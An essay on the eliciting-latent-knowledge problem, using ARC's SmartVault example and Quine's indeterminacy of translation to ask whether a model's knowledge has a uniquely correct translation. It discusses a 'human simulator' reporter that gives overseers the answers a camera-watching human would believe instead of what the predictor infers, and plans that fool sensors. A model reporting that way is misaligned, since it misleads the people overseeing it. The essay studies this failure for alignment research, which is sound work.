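# Does eliciting a model's knowledge require a uniquely correct translation?

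## The problem: getting a model to report what it knows

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot observe. For example, a model that predicts a security camera's output may have information about whether someone has tampered with the camera, and that information will not show in the picture. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make powerful AI systems do what their developers intend.

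Getting a model to report what it knows is partly a matter of finding training data and an objective that make it answer honestly. The problem is also philosophical, because a model may describe the world in concepts quite unlike human ones, and its knowledge would then need translating before a human could use it. Philosophers who follow W. V. Quine hold that a translation need not have a single correct result. If that is true for AI models too, it is unclear what would count as a model reporting what it knows.

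### A vault, a diamond and a camera

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators (locks, doors and other moving parts), built to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system works them instead. The system's central part is a *predictor*, a trained model that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure tries many action sequences to find one whose forecast gets a high rating.

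The design is meant to work without anyone understanding the actions, which is also its weakness. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others swap it for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture while a thief steals the real one. The forecast videos look equally good in all these cases, so they get equally high ratings, and the search does not favour the plans that keep the diamond.

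Extra cameras would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat any set of sensors, and because an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard against his own security system is already in trouble. Their alternative is to have the predictor report what it knows. Suppose a thief will doctor the feed, and the predictor correctly forecasts, for that reason, that the camera will keep showing a diamond. Then the computation that produced the forecast must have taken the doctoring into account. In that sense the predictor "knows" about it, though they don't formally define knowledge. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an honest "no", he could reject the plan without finding out how the trick worked.

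To ask such questions, the developers attach a *reporter*, a component that takes in the predictor's internal state and a question in ordinary language, and outputs an answer. The obvious way to train it is to start with scenes in which a weak AI runs the actuators, so that people can follow everything that happens and any tampering is crude enough to spot. People answer questions about these scenes, and the developers reward the reporter for matching their answers. The developers hope that it will go on answering truthfully in scenes that people cannot follow.

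### Two ways to compute an answer

Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what the reporter has learned to compute. To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows, in which the probability of each node's value depends on the nodes that point to it. A node can represent whether the diamond is in the room, or something as low-level as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the values of the nodes for the first part of the video and for the actions, works out the probabilities of all the other nodes together, and uses them to forecast the second part of the video. The human who labels the training data uses a different network and also watches the second part of the video. She infers what probably happened and answers the question from the relevant nodes in her network.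 Christiano and colleagues concede that real systems are messier than this, but they doubt that the mess would make an honest reporter any easier to train.

A reporter can fill in the human's network in more than one way. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's finished picture of the situation, node by node, into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point (x, y, z) that records what is at that point, while the human has a single node for where the diamond is, with options such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond, sets the human's node to the option that covers that point, and then answers from the human's nodes.

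The *human simulator* skips nearly all of this. It takes only the video, the actions and the forecast of the rest of the video, and runs the human's own process of inference on them. It then fills in the human's nodes with the result and answers from those. It therefore outputs what she would believe after watching the screen, rather than what she should believe given what the predictor has inferred, which is what the direct translator outputs.

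Christiano and colleagues also write both reporters out exactly, for a toy universe that runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models individual cells. The humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that move about. Take the question whether some object is at a given place and time. Let w stand for a complete history of the grid, P(w) for the predictor's probability for that history, and o(w) for what humans would observe in it. Let T(w) be 1 if the history contains the pattern of cells that makes up the object, and 0 if it does not. Let H(o(w)) be the probability that a human would give to the object's being there after observing o(w). Summing over all histories, the two reporters output:

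- Direct translator: Σ P(w) · T(w)
- Human simulator: Σ P(w) · H(o(w))

In the second formula, a history affects the answer only through what humans observe of it.

Suppose that, in the vault example, the predictor assigns 95% probability to histories in which a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake and 5% to histories in which the real diamond stays. All of these histories produce the same video, and a person who watched it would be 99% sure that the diamond was safe. The direct translator reports a 5% chance that the diamond is there, while the human simulator reports 99%.

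In the scenes that make up the training data, no such gap opens:

| Scene | In the training data? | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief grabs the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief swaps in a perfect fake | No, since people would mislabel it | No | Yes |

If the labellers make no mistakes, both reporters match every label, so training penalises both equally and we can't predict which one it will produce. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator matches the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

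The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for a training method that would reliably produce the direct translator. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, though most of the submissions explored approaches it had already considered. The problem remains open. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Researchers still use ARC's names for the two rival reporters, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) does when it sets out the problem.

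### When the model's concepts are not ours

The discussion so far assumes that the direct translator is well defined and merely hard to obtain. That is true for a grid of points and a list of places. But *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's short announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Those two models may fit together much less neatly than the grid and the list do. A difference between the concepts that the AI and the human use to describe the world is called an *ontology mismatch*.

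A predictor might model the vault as atoms in empty space, with no variable that stands for a diamond, a pedestal or a thief. A translator would then have to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond, and which changes to an arrangement leave it the same diamond. That would be laborious, but people know roughly how to do it, since physics and chemistry already connect atoms with everyday objects. Christiano and colleagues find the example useful to think about but do not expect it to occur. If it did, they think the right translation would be comparatively easy to pick out.

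They worry most about a mismatch that isn't just a difference in level of detail. The model's internal variables might not be anything a human would recognise as an abstraction. One possibility they mention is a model that reasons directly about a mass of correlations, capturing real regularities without sorting them into objects, parts and kinds. In the vault example, no variable or tidy group of variables in such a predictor would correspond to the diamond. Thousands of small statistical dependencies would jointly produce the right video, and the diamond's absence would somehow be spread across them. As support, they point to the large language models of the time, in which researchers could recognise some structures but could not make sense of many others.

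Researchers disagree about how alien real models are. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 position paper, argues that machines have concepts that humans lack, and that even concepts which look shared will turn out to differ on careful inspection. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) are more optimistic in *Natural Latents*. They note that neural networks seem to contain much that humans can interpret, and that researchers have merged separately trained networks, which suggests that different networks arrive at similar internal representations. They conclude that concepts converge by default, at least to a large extent. This is real evidence, but it comes mostly from structures that people recognised, and people who look for human-like concepts in a network are prone to find them. It supports weaker conclusions about the rest of the network.

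Wentworth and Lorell also ask when a translation can be guaranteed. They consider two agents who make identical predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, a situation they trace to Quine. Suppose that separate parts of the observed world are independent of one another given the value of a hidden variable in one agent's model, and that any one of those parts is enough to determine that value. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example, because every portion of the gas reveals it and the portions are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that such a variable is always a function of the other agent's hidden variables, as long as the parts are also independent given those variables. Without further assumptions, no other variables have this guarantee.

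One can infer from the theorem that it does not guarantee a translation for the diamond after a perfect swap, which is the case the owner cares about. After such a swap, no stretch of the video is enough to work out whether the diamond is there, so its presence fails the second condition relative to the video. A translation may still exist, and other observations might guarantee one.

### Is there a right translation?

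In the Game of Life example, T(w) is easy to write down because the objects simply are patterns of cells. For a predictor made of tangled correlations, nobody has a T to write down, and it is unclear what would make a candidate correct. Christiano and colleagues' intuition is that the predictor's network and the human's network both make good predictions because each corresponds to reality, and that a direct translator would map the predictor's network to reality and reality to the human's network. But they write that they have "no precise way to specify what these functions should do", or even to explain why such functions should exist. *ELK Thought Dump*, an essay that treats ELK as a problem about meaning, argues that talk of good and bad translations has little content until someone explains what it is to translate usefully from one perspective into another.

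Fitting the data is not enough to make a mapping acceptable, because the human simulator fits the data too. Developers therefore have to impose further constraints, such as requiring the reporter's answers about different scenes to be consistent with one another. Suppose several translators satisfy every constraint the developers can think of, but each identifies "the diamond" in the predictor's internal state in a slightly different way. Is there still a right answer to "Is the diamond there?", and does the owner need one to be safe?

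On one view, a correct translation exists, and a reporter that misses it has not reported what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues lean towards this view, saying there should be some "correct" reporter. They compare the task to receiving the computer code that runs our universe. The rules might be completely unfamiliar, but once someone found the true match between the code and everyday life, it might be obvious that it was right. They admit that this is a hope, and that they cannot yet describe how anyone would recognise the match.

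A more pragmatic view is that safety needs only answers good enough for the decision at hand. Two translators might disagree about where the diamond ends and its setting begins. But if both report an empty pedestal whenever a thief has taken the stone, the owner rejects the same plans whichever he consults. Christiano and colleagues also allow for this view, since they restrict their version of the problem to questions with unambiguous answers.

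Sceptics reply that the problem is ill-posed, because if nothing makes one translation correct, there is no fact about what the model knows for a reporter to get right or wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give this doubt some support in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, where they argue that claims about the beliefs and goals of today's language models are at best difficult to establish and at worst may be underdetermined.

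## What Quine said translation leaves open

The sceptics' doubt comes from an argument about human languages. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that people could write two manuals for translating one language into another that both fit everything the speakers say or would say, yet contradict each other. On his view, no further fact would make one manual right and the other wrong. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*. He still thought that translation was possible and that some manuals were better than others, and he took care to work out how much the evidence does settle.

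### A linguist without an interpreter

Translators can usually rely on related words, as between English and Frisian, or on standard equivalents built up through a shared cultural history, as between English and Hungarian. Quine imagined a case without such help, *radical translation*, in which a linguist has to work out the language of a people whom no outsider has met. The linguist's only evidence is what happens around the speakers and how they behave.

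A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess at the translation. He can't learn much more just by listening. Suppose the language has one-word sentences for "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so the linguist can't tell that she would have agreed to the other two. He has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether people assent, dissent or do neither.

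That requires knowing what assent sounds like. In the example, people answer the linguist's questions with "Evet" or "Yok". He repeats their remarks to them, expecting them to agree with what they have just said, and takes the more frequent answer to be "yes". He also tries each word as a reply to their remarks and sees which leaves them calmer. If he guesses wrong, his later work will go badly and he will have to start again.

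With assent and dissent in hand, Quine defined a rough substitute for meaning that he called *stimulus meaning*. A stimulation is a stretch of sensory input, such as the changing pattern of light that reaches the eye over a few seconds. Take one speaker at one moment, and a sentence S. Its affirmative stimulus meaning collects every stimulation that would turn her dissent into assent. More exactly, a stimulation s counts if some other stimulation s′ meets both of these conditions:

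- after s′, the speaker would dissent from S if someone asked;
- after s, coming next, she would assent to S if someone asked again.

Swapping "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the stimulus meaning of S is the pair of its affirmative and negative stimulus meanings. The change of verdict matters because it shows that s prompted the assent. Without that change, irrelevant stimulations would also count. For example, someone who believes that a friend is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, whatever is in front of him.

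Quine defines stimulus meaning in terms of patterns of light rather than rabbits, because a good counterfeit would produce the same pattern as a real rabbit. The perfect fake in the vault is a similar case. If the camera feed is the only stimulation, a translation that only matched people's stimulus meanings would give the human simulator's answers. This is an inference from the definition, since Quine had no such case in mind. Someone who could walk up to the pedestal and test the stone would receive stimulations that the feed does not provide, which might change her verdict.

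### What the evidence settles

Stimulus meanings seldom match exactly, even for "Gavagai" and "Rabbit". Quine imagined a local fly, unknown to the linguist, that stays close to rabbits. Local speakers who see the fly near a blur in the grass will assent to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, seeing the same thing, would not assent to "Rabbit?". Quine thought no experiment could determine whether the fly has become part of what "Gavagai" means or the speakers just know something about flies. So the linguist accepts a close match and attributes the remaining differences to interference.

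The method works best for what he called *observation sentences*, where nearly everyone gives the same verdict after the same stimulation. Some sentences are more observational than others. "Red" is among the most observational, "Rabbit" is a little less so, and "Bachelor" is among the least, because whether you assent to "Bachelor?" when you see a man's face depends on what you happen to know about him. The linguist's translation of an observation sentence may be wrong, but only in the way that any generalisation from samples may be wrong, since the two stimulus meanings either roughly agree or don't.

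The linguist can also identify some logical words. An expression is negation if adding it to any short sentence turns assent into dissent and dissent into assent. It is "and" if speakers assent to the compound exactly when they would assent to both parts, and "or" if they dissent from the compound exactly when they would dissent from both. The sentences must be short because people lose track of long ones. The linguist cannot identify "all" and "some" this way. The truth of "All rabbits are timid" depends on which objects the word "rabbit" applies to, and stimulus meanings do not determine that.

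According to Quine, the linguist can also recognise sentences that people assent to whatever happens, and check whether two sentences always get the same verdict from the same speaker. If he learns the language as a child would, he can even translate sentences such as "Bachelor", whose truth varies with the occasion, by consulting his own reactions in both languages. This gives him a substantial base, but it doesn't cover most of what people say.

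### How the linguist builds a manual

To go further, the linguist makes what Quine called *analytical hypotheses*. He divides the speech he has heard into short recurring pieces and treats them as words. He pairs these with English words and constructions so that the pairings reproduce the translations he already has. Then he uses the same pairings to translate sentences he has no independent way to check. The finished manual translates each of the language's infinitely many sentences into English, and for most of them the pairings are the only support for the translation.

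Even if the sentence "Gavagai" matches the sentence "Rabbit", the word "gavagai" might apply to whole rabbits, to brief temporal stages of rabbits, or to attached parts of rabbits. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of one and to a part of one. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he needs a translation of "is the same as". If he takes some local construction to mean "are the same", he will conclude from the answers that gavagais are rabbits. If he takes it to mean "are stages of the same animal", he will conclude from the same answers that gavagais are rabbit stages, so both pairs of translations fit the answers.

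Quine thought that this kind of mutual adjustment could run through the whole manual. A linguist can independently check only a small share of the sentences he must translate, and he relies on his own sense of which expressions are alike to translate the rest. Someone with a different sense of likeness could therefore produce a different manual that fits every disposition to speak just as well. The two manuals would differ in more than wording, since each would rule out translations that the other gives. Quine allowed that one manual might even translate a sentence as something true and the other as something false, as long as no stimulation would encourage assent to either.

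Quine gave no real example of two such manuals, explaining that an example would require doing the whole translation twice. That is a fair excuse, but the argument then rests on how thin the evidence looks. In a paper on machine translation, Dolan (1967) objected that the doctrine does not follow from Quine's analysis. The full evidence may settle a question that part of it leaves open.

### Words and whole sentences

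The rabbit stages illustrate only a mild form of indeterminacy, *indeterminacy of reference*, in which two translations differ on what the words stand for but give the whole sentence the same import. "There's a rabbit" and "There are undetached rabbit parts", for example, are true in the same situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine did not explicitly separate this form from a second one in 1960 but came to treat the two very differently. He thought he could prove indeterminacy of reference almost trivially, by systematically swapping each object for another and adjusting the predicates to compensate.

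With *holophrastic indeterminacy*, rival translations of a whole sentence differ in import. Quine had no proof of this, and in some late work he called it a "conjecture". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the two lines of argument for indeterminacy, one "from below", which starts with reference, and one "from above", which starts with whole sentences.

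The argument from above is roughly that if two theories of the world have all the same observable consequences, a translator who has matched the speakers' observation sentences could credit them with either theory. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a translation must presumably preserve the links among sentences as well as the links between sentences and stimulations. For example, people who accept one sentence may tend to accept a certain other one. It is unclear whether two translation manuals could preserve all of those links and still disagree about what whole sentences mean. Bostrom argues in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* that indeterminacy is in one sense a matter of degree, and that the degree is probably not very high.

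The difference between the two forms matters for eliciting a model's knowledge because the owner of the vault wants an answer to a whole question. If one reporter takes some internal variable to stand for the diamond and another takes it to stand for the diamond's present stage, neither will report a diamond after a thief has taken it. Only the holophrastic form could give the owner two acceptable reporters with opposite answers, and Quine had a weaker case for that form.

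### A good manual need not be the only correct one

Quine was also a pragmatist about translation. He thought people translate successfully all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his test of success from *Pursuit of Truth* (1990): "Success in communication is judged by smoothness of conversation", together with how often people's reactions are predictable and how coherent and plausible their testimony is. The test doesn't involve matching ideas in two minds. By this standard, a translation manual can be good even if a different one would be just as good.

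*Indeterminacy of Translation Again* (Quine, 1987) lists several practical canons that translators use to narrow down the possible translations. Successive remarks are probably related. The translator should prefer to credit people with beliefs that are reasonable or that fit their way of life, and should hesitate to translate an assertion as a glaring falsehood. But he should not make the grammar very complicated just to make their beliefs plausible, because the speakers had to be able to learn their language. He then tries out the translation manual. If he can bargain with people successfully and talk to them smoothly, it is probably working. If they look baffled or give answers that don't fit, he should suspect the manual.

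Quine strongly preferred translations that attribute sensible beliefs to people, but he allowed exceptions. If a translation had people asserting "p and not p", he would blame the translation, because a bad translation is more likely than people being that silly. But he was prepared to translate a firmly held local belief as "All rabbits are men reincarnate" if every way of avoiding it made the rest of the manual much more complicated.

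On Quine's view, translation can still be very useful. Some manuals are plainly bad because they mistranslate observation sentences or the word for "not", but a translator can legitimately choose among the rest for practical reasons. In ELK terms, several translations may meet every constraint we are prepared to impose, and a developer can pick one and use it.

Quine did not promise that the canons of translation lead to the truth about meaning. Linguists tend to translate a short foreign word as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part", on the principle that conspicuous wholes get the simpler names. Quine had no objection to this principle "unless mistaken for a substantive law of speech behavior". He also did not accept a manual's success in use as evidence for the translations that nobody can check, because those translations could never cause a failure. And he nowhere suggested that two good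 manuals must agree on any particular sentence whose translation the evidence leaves unsettled. A pragmatist about ELK needs at least that much agreement on the questions that decisions depend on, and will have to find support for it outside Quine.

The canons also create a problem for ELK that Quine did not discuss. A human simulator satisfies them extremely well. Its answers are fluent and coherent, and a person watching the screen will find them all plausible because they match what she would believe anyway. A direct translator will sometimes report that the diamond is gone while the screen shows it on its pedestal, which at first looks like a glaring falsehood. Quine's linguist can reasonably assume that the speakers see roughly what he sees, but a developer who wants to learn what the predictor has inferred beyond the camera feed can't give plausibility the same weight.

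### Is it only ordinary underdetermination?

Scientists are used to evidence that leaves several theories standing. *Underdetermination* is the claim that the available evidence does not settle which hypothesis is true, though one of them may be. A. W. Moore sets out how this differs from indeterminacy in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*. Take two incompatible accounts that fit all possible evidence. If only one of them also fits the physical facts, then the choice is merely underdetermined, because there is something for the true account to be true of. If both fit all the physical facts, the choice between them is indeterminate. On Quine's view, the three claims compare like this:

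| Claim | What stays open | Would all the physical facts settle it? | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdetermination of a scientific theory | Which theory is true, given all possible observations | Yes | He doubted that a significant version of it was easy to state |
| Indeterminacy of reference | What the words in a sentence stand for | No | A short proof by systematic swapping |
| Holophrastic indeterminacy | The import of the whole sentence | No | No proof; later a "conjecture" |

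The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in the late 1960s that Quine had shown only that translation is underdetermined, meaning that it goes beyond its evidence, as every empirical theory does. Physicists choose among the theories that fit their evidence partly on grounds of simplicity, and nobody infers that there is no fact about electrons. Linguists choose on similar grounds, and Chomsky saw no reason why this should make translation indeterminate if it does not make physics indeterminate. On his view, a hypothesis about a language could be true or false of the people who speak it.

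Quine replied that the indeterminacy of translation is additional to underdetermination. If we settled on one complete theory of nature, the physicist would have nothing left to choose, but the translator would still have two manuals compatible with the location of every particle. Quine had already drawn the contrast in 1960, when he wrote that for a typical analytical hypothesis there is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about". He granted that we can call a sentence of physics true only from within some theory, but this seldom causes difficulty because we always have a theory. In translation, we wonder what a foreigner meant before we have adopted any manual.

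The reply shows that indeterminacy and underdetermination are different claims, but it does less to show that translation is indeterminate. Martin and Smith (1974) separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that several translations fit all the evidence, that a translation is correct only relative to a manual, and that there is no fact of the matter. Someone could accept the first and deny the third, and Martin and Smith argue that linguistics is no more indeterminate than physics. Moore asks how anyone could know that rival theories in biology are merely underdetermined while rival manuals are indeterminate. If the complete theory of nature includes facts that fix what people mean, then settling the theory settles the translation. Quine assumed that it would not include them. Chomsky's objection therefore does not refute the thesis, but it does show that Quine needed that assumption,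 for which he had argued mainly from behaviour.

### Looking inside the predictor

Developers have far more evidence than a predictor's behaviour. They can record every number in its internal state, change some of the numbers, rerun the forecast from the same starting point, and repeat this for as many scenes as they like. A field linguist cannot do anything similar to a speaker, so the comparison with radical translation may seem to fail.

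Quine left such evidence out on purpose. "To look deep into the subject's head would be inappropriate even if feasible", he wrote, because the linguist studies the usage a community teaches its members, not the peculiarities of one person's brain. In his 1987 article he went further and called a behaviourist approach mandatory in linguistics. Children learn to speak by watching others and having their attempts corrected, so whatever happens in a speaker's mind between these public checks makes no difference to whether she has mastered the language.

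This reasoning is about public languages and does not transfer well to a predictor. Nobody taught the predictor a shared language for expressing its internal states, and no community corrects how it uses those states. It learned to forecast video, and its peculiar wiring is what a developer wants to understand. So there is no good reason to restrict the evidence to behaviour, and an argument that starts from how little behaviour reveals is much weaker here. Dolan's complaint about partial evidence applies even more strongly to a predictor, because the rest of the evidence is available.

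This does not refute Quine's stronger claim, however. He considered the objection that a bilingual person must know the right translations, because a sentence and its translation correspond to a single state of her nerves. Quine granted that there is such a state, but argued that it would show only that she has a private translation manual. Another bilingual person could speak both languages in just the same way and have an incompatible manual.

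A reporter is in much the same position as that bilingual. Developers could examine the mapping in its weights from the predictor's states to English and learn which translation it uses. That alone wouldn't show them that the translation is correct, since another reporter could have a different mapping in its weights. The predictor's own states aren't labeled in English either. In *Ontological Relativity*, an essay quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine calls the contrary picture, in which meanings are exhibits and words are their labels, the "myth of a museum".

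A principle that connects physical facts with meaning could close the gap. Moore notes that someone who rejects Quine's distinction can appeal to facts about the nervous system, or about the causal relations between the use of a word and the things it applies to. For the vault, the principle might be that an internal state represents the diamond's presence if the diamond's presence normally causes that state and the predictor's forecasts depend on the state in suitable ways. Given that principle, experiments on the predictor would be evidence for or against particular translations. Developers could alter the state, see whether the forecasts change as they would if the diamond were missing, and reject any reporter whose answers did not reflect the result.

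Quine could respond that adopting the principle merely adds another canon, and that a different principle would have picked a different translation. I see no experiment that would decide this, because both sides expect the same results. The developer can use the principle whether it is a discovery about meaning or a convention, but it may not single out one translation. In a predictor made of tangled correlations, many overlapping sets of variables might respond to the diamond and affect the forecasts, and some of these sets might conflict in unusual cases.

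Quine's position allows for facts about what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he took most everyday reports of belief to be true or false because of states of the believer's nerves, which would show up in what she does or would do. He did not expect a belief to have the same neural pattern each time it occurs. If that holds for predictors too, a developer might find no single component that always stands for "someone has tampered with the camera", yet each time the predictor is reported to believe this, it might be in a state that makes the report true.

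Quine wrote that indeterminacy varies across a language. The firmer a sentence's direct links with sensory stimulation, the less its translations can diverge from one manual to another. His example at the opposite extreme was "Neutrinos lack mass". Anyone who translates that for people without physics will have to coin words or stretch old ones, with little guidance from what those people already say. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is much closer to "There's a rabbit". The camera feed may not reveal a theft, but many other possible observations would, and a translation that got the theft wrong would have to fit those too.

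## When rival translations lead to the same answer or the same decision

Quine gave no reason to expect that two good translations will agree on the questions an owner cares about. Whether they agree depends on how they differ. Suppose the developers count a translation as *acceptable* if it meets every constraint they are prepared to impose. For a given scene and a given question, such as "Has anyone tampered with the camera?", having several acceptable translations can be harmless in two ways:

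- *Answer-invariance*: all acceptable translations give the same answer.
- *Decision-invariance*: all acceptable translations recommend the same action, even if their answers differ somewhat.

Rival translations that give the same answer also lead to the same decision, as long as the owner's choice depends only on the answer. Translations that give different answers can still lead to the same decision. For example, an owner who gets "probably" from one reporter and "almost certainly" from another may cancel the plan either way. The pragmatic reply to Quine, or *pragmatic deflation*, is the claim that indeterminacy is harmless here because the answers people need to make decisions do not depend on which translation is used.

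### Relabelling the whole vault

Quine's short proof that reference is indeterminate relies on *proxy functions*, which he defines as any explicit one-to-one transformations of the objects we talk about (quoted in Reynolds 1994, *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*). We reinterpret each name as standing for the proxy of its old object, and each predicate as applying to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. For example, *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a lecture handout, pairs each object with the whole world minus that object. "Harry is tall" is then about everything except Harry, and it is still true, because "is tall" now applies to the world minus any tall thing.

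A small vault shows why this works. Suppose the only objects are four cells: the pedestal (cell 1), the floor (cell 2), the doorway (cell 3) and the street (cell 4). Each cell's proxy is the next cell, and cell 4's proxy is cell 1.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | Proxy interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "The pedestal" | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
| "The floor" | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
| "The doorway" | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
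| "The street" | Cell 4 | Cell 1 |
| "holds the diamond" | Applies to the cell with the diamond in it | Applies to the cell after the one with the diamond in it |

Take the sentence "The pedestal holds the diamond". If the diamond is in cell 1, the sentence is true on both interpretations. On the usual interpretation, the name stands for cell 1 and the predicate applies to cell 1. On the proxy interpretation, the name stands for cell 2 and the predicate applies to cell 2. Now suppose a thief has carried the diamond into the street. The sentence is then false on both interpretations. On the usual interpretation, the name still stands for cell 1, but the predicate applies only to cell 4. On the proxy interpretation, the name still stands for cell 2, but the predicate applies only to cell 1.

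Every sentence keeps its truth value when objects are replaced by their proxies. Let f be the proxy function, a an object and F the set of things a predicate applies to. Because f is one-to-one, f(a) is a proxy of something in F exactly when a is in F. The same is true of relations such as "is next to", with pairs in place of single objects. Sentences with "not", "and" and "or" get their truth values from their parts, so they keep theirs too. So does "Some cell holds the diamond", because every cell is the proxy of exactly one cell.

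A proxy interpretation leaves each sentence true in exactly the same histories as before, so the direct translator reports the same probability for it. The translator's answers therefore stay the same for every question anyone could ask about the vault.

The adjustment has to be complete, though. If someone shifted the names but not the predicates, "The pedestal holds the diamond" would be false whenever the diamond was safe, and the people labelling the training scenes would notice at once.

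Philosophers disagree about what proxy functions prove. According to *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz 2005), the argument also needs the premise that only the use of language, described in behavioural terms, determines what words refer to. Reynolds objects that the proxy translations are not as good as the ordinary one, even by Quine's own standards. Suppose the proxy of London is Mount Everest. Someone who became convinced that Everest had never existed would still assent to "London is foggy", but not to the sentence about Everest that is supposed to translate it. The dispute makes no difference to the owner, because developers can discard the proxy translations if Reynolds is right, and can keep them and get the same answers if he is wrong.

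### Two scales for one temperature

The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted much of Quine's argument but did not conclude that there are no facts about meaning. He compared rival interpretations to scales of measurement. Water freezes at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody infers from this that its freezing point is indeterminate. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes another of his examples. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then so do −17, −2 and +13, which are the first three numbers multiplied by 15, minus 32. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, he took meaning to be the structure that all the competing interpretations share.

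Comparing translations to temperature scales suggests a way to tell which differences between them matter. "Turn on the heating below freezing" leads to the same action in Celsius or Fahrenheit, once the threshold is converted. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit: 20 degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Davidson held that such a claim never marked a significant distinction. If acceptable translations disagreed about exactly where the diamond ends and its setting begins, the owner could say the same about that difference.

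He can't say it about theft, because he already knows that theft matters. The comparison also assumes that people know which scale they are reading. A thermometer reading of "30" with no unit could be a hot day in Celsius or a frost in Fahrenheit. The owner hears the reporter's "yes" as ordinary English, so the answers must be safe to read that way. Proxy interpretations pass this test because they preserve the truth value of every sentence.

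### The human simulator is not another scale

No conversion could turn the human simulator's answers into the direct translator's, so the two are not just different ways of describing the same facts. A conversion between scales has to match each reading on one with a single reading on the other, but the human simulator's "yes" matches the direct translator's "yes" when the diamond is safe and its "no" when a hacked camera hides a theft.

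The human simulator gives real information about what a person would believe after watching the screen, but the owner asked about the diamond.

The human simulator is wrong about the theft, so it isn't an example of indeterminacy. Sentence-level indeterminacy would be harder to deal with. Suppose one acceptable translation of the predictor's state gave "The diamond is on the pedestal" and another gave "A thief has taken the diamond". If no further fact made either translation correct, no experiment on the predictor could settle which sentence it believed.

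Davidson's comparison with measurement might still apply in principle. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) argues that indeterminacy of truth, like indeterminacy of reference, has an equivalent in the theory of measurement. That would not help the owner much, since he acts on one sentence and not on the whole translation manual needed to interpret it.

But even this kind of indeterminacy would be about the predictor's state, not about the vault. Whether the stone is on the pedestal doesn't depend on which translation the developers use, and the owner's losses depend on the stone. He may never find out what the predictor "really" believed, but he can still ask which action makes sense given the answers he has, even if they disagree.

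### Acting on answers that differ

Suppose the owner loses 1 unit by halting a harmless plan, 20 units by running a plan that involves tampering, and nothing by making the right choice. If the probability of tampering is p, halting has an expected loss of 1 − p and running has an expected loss of 20p. Halting has the lower expected loss when 1 − p < 20p, that is, when p is greater than 1/21, or about 0.048.

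The table applies this rule to two scenes, each with three acceptable translations. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Scene | Probability of tampering | Expected cost of halting | Expected cost of running | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 14.00 | Halt |
| A | 0.85 | 0.15 | 17.00 | Halt |
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19.00 | Halt |
| B | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.40 | Run |
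| B | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.80 | Run |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 6.00 | Halt |

In scene A the probabilities differ by as much as 25 percentage points, yet every translation leads to the decision to halt, so the owner doesn't need to know which translation is best. In scene B the translations lead to different decisions, although two of them differ by only 2 points.

Whether a disagreement matters also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm were five times as bad as a missed case of tampering, the threshold would be 5/6, or about 0.83. The translation that gives 0.70 in scene A would then lead to running the plan, while the other two would still lead to halting it.

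### What to do when translations split

Economists often have to choose a policy when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. A quantity is *partially identified* if the data and assumptions narrow it down to a set of values but not to one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this is close to what philosophers call underdetermination, and that a decision-maker can choose an action by considering how it would do under each of the remaining theories, without picking one and rejecting the rest.

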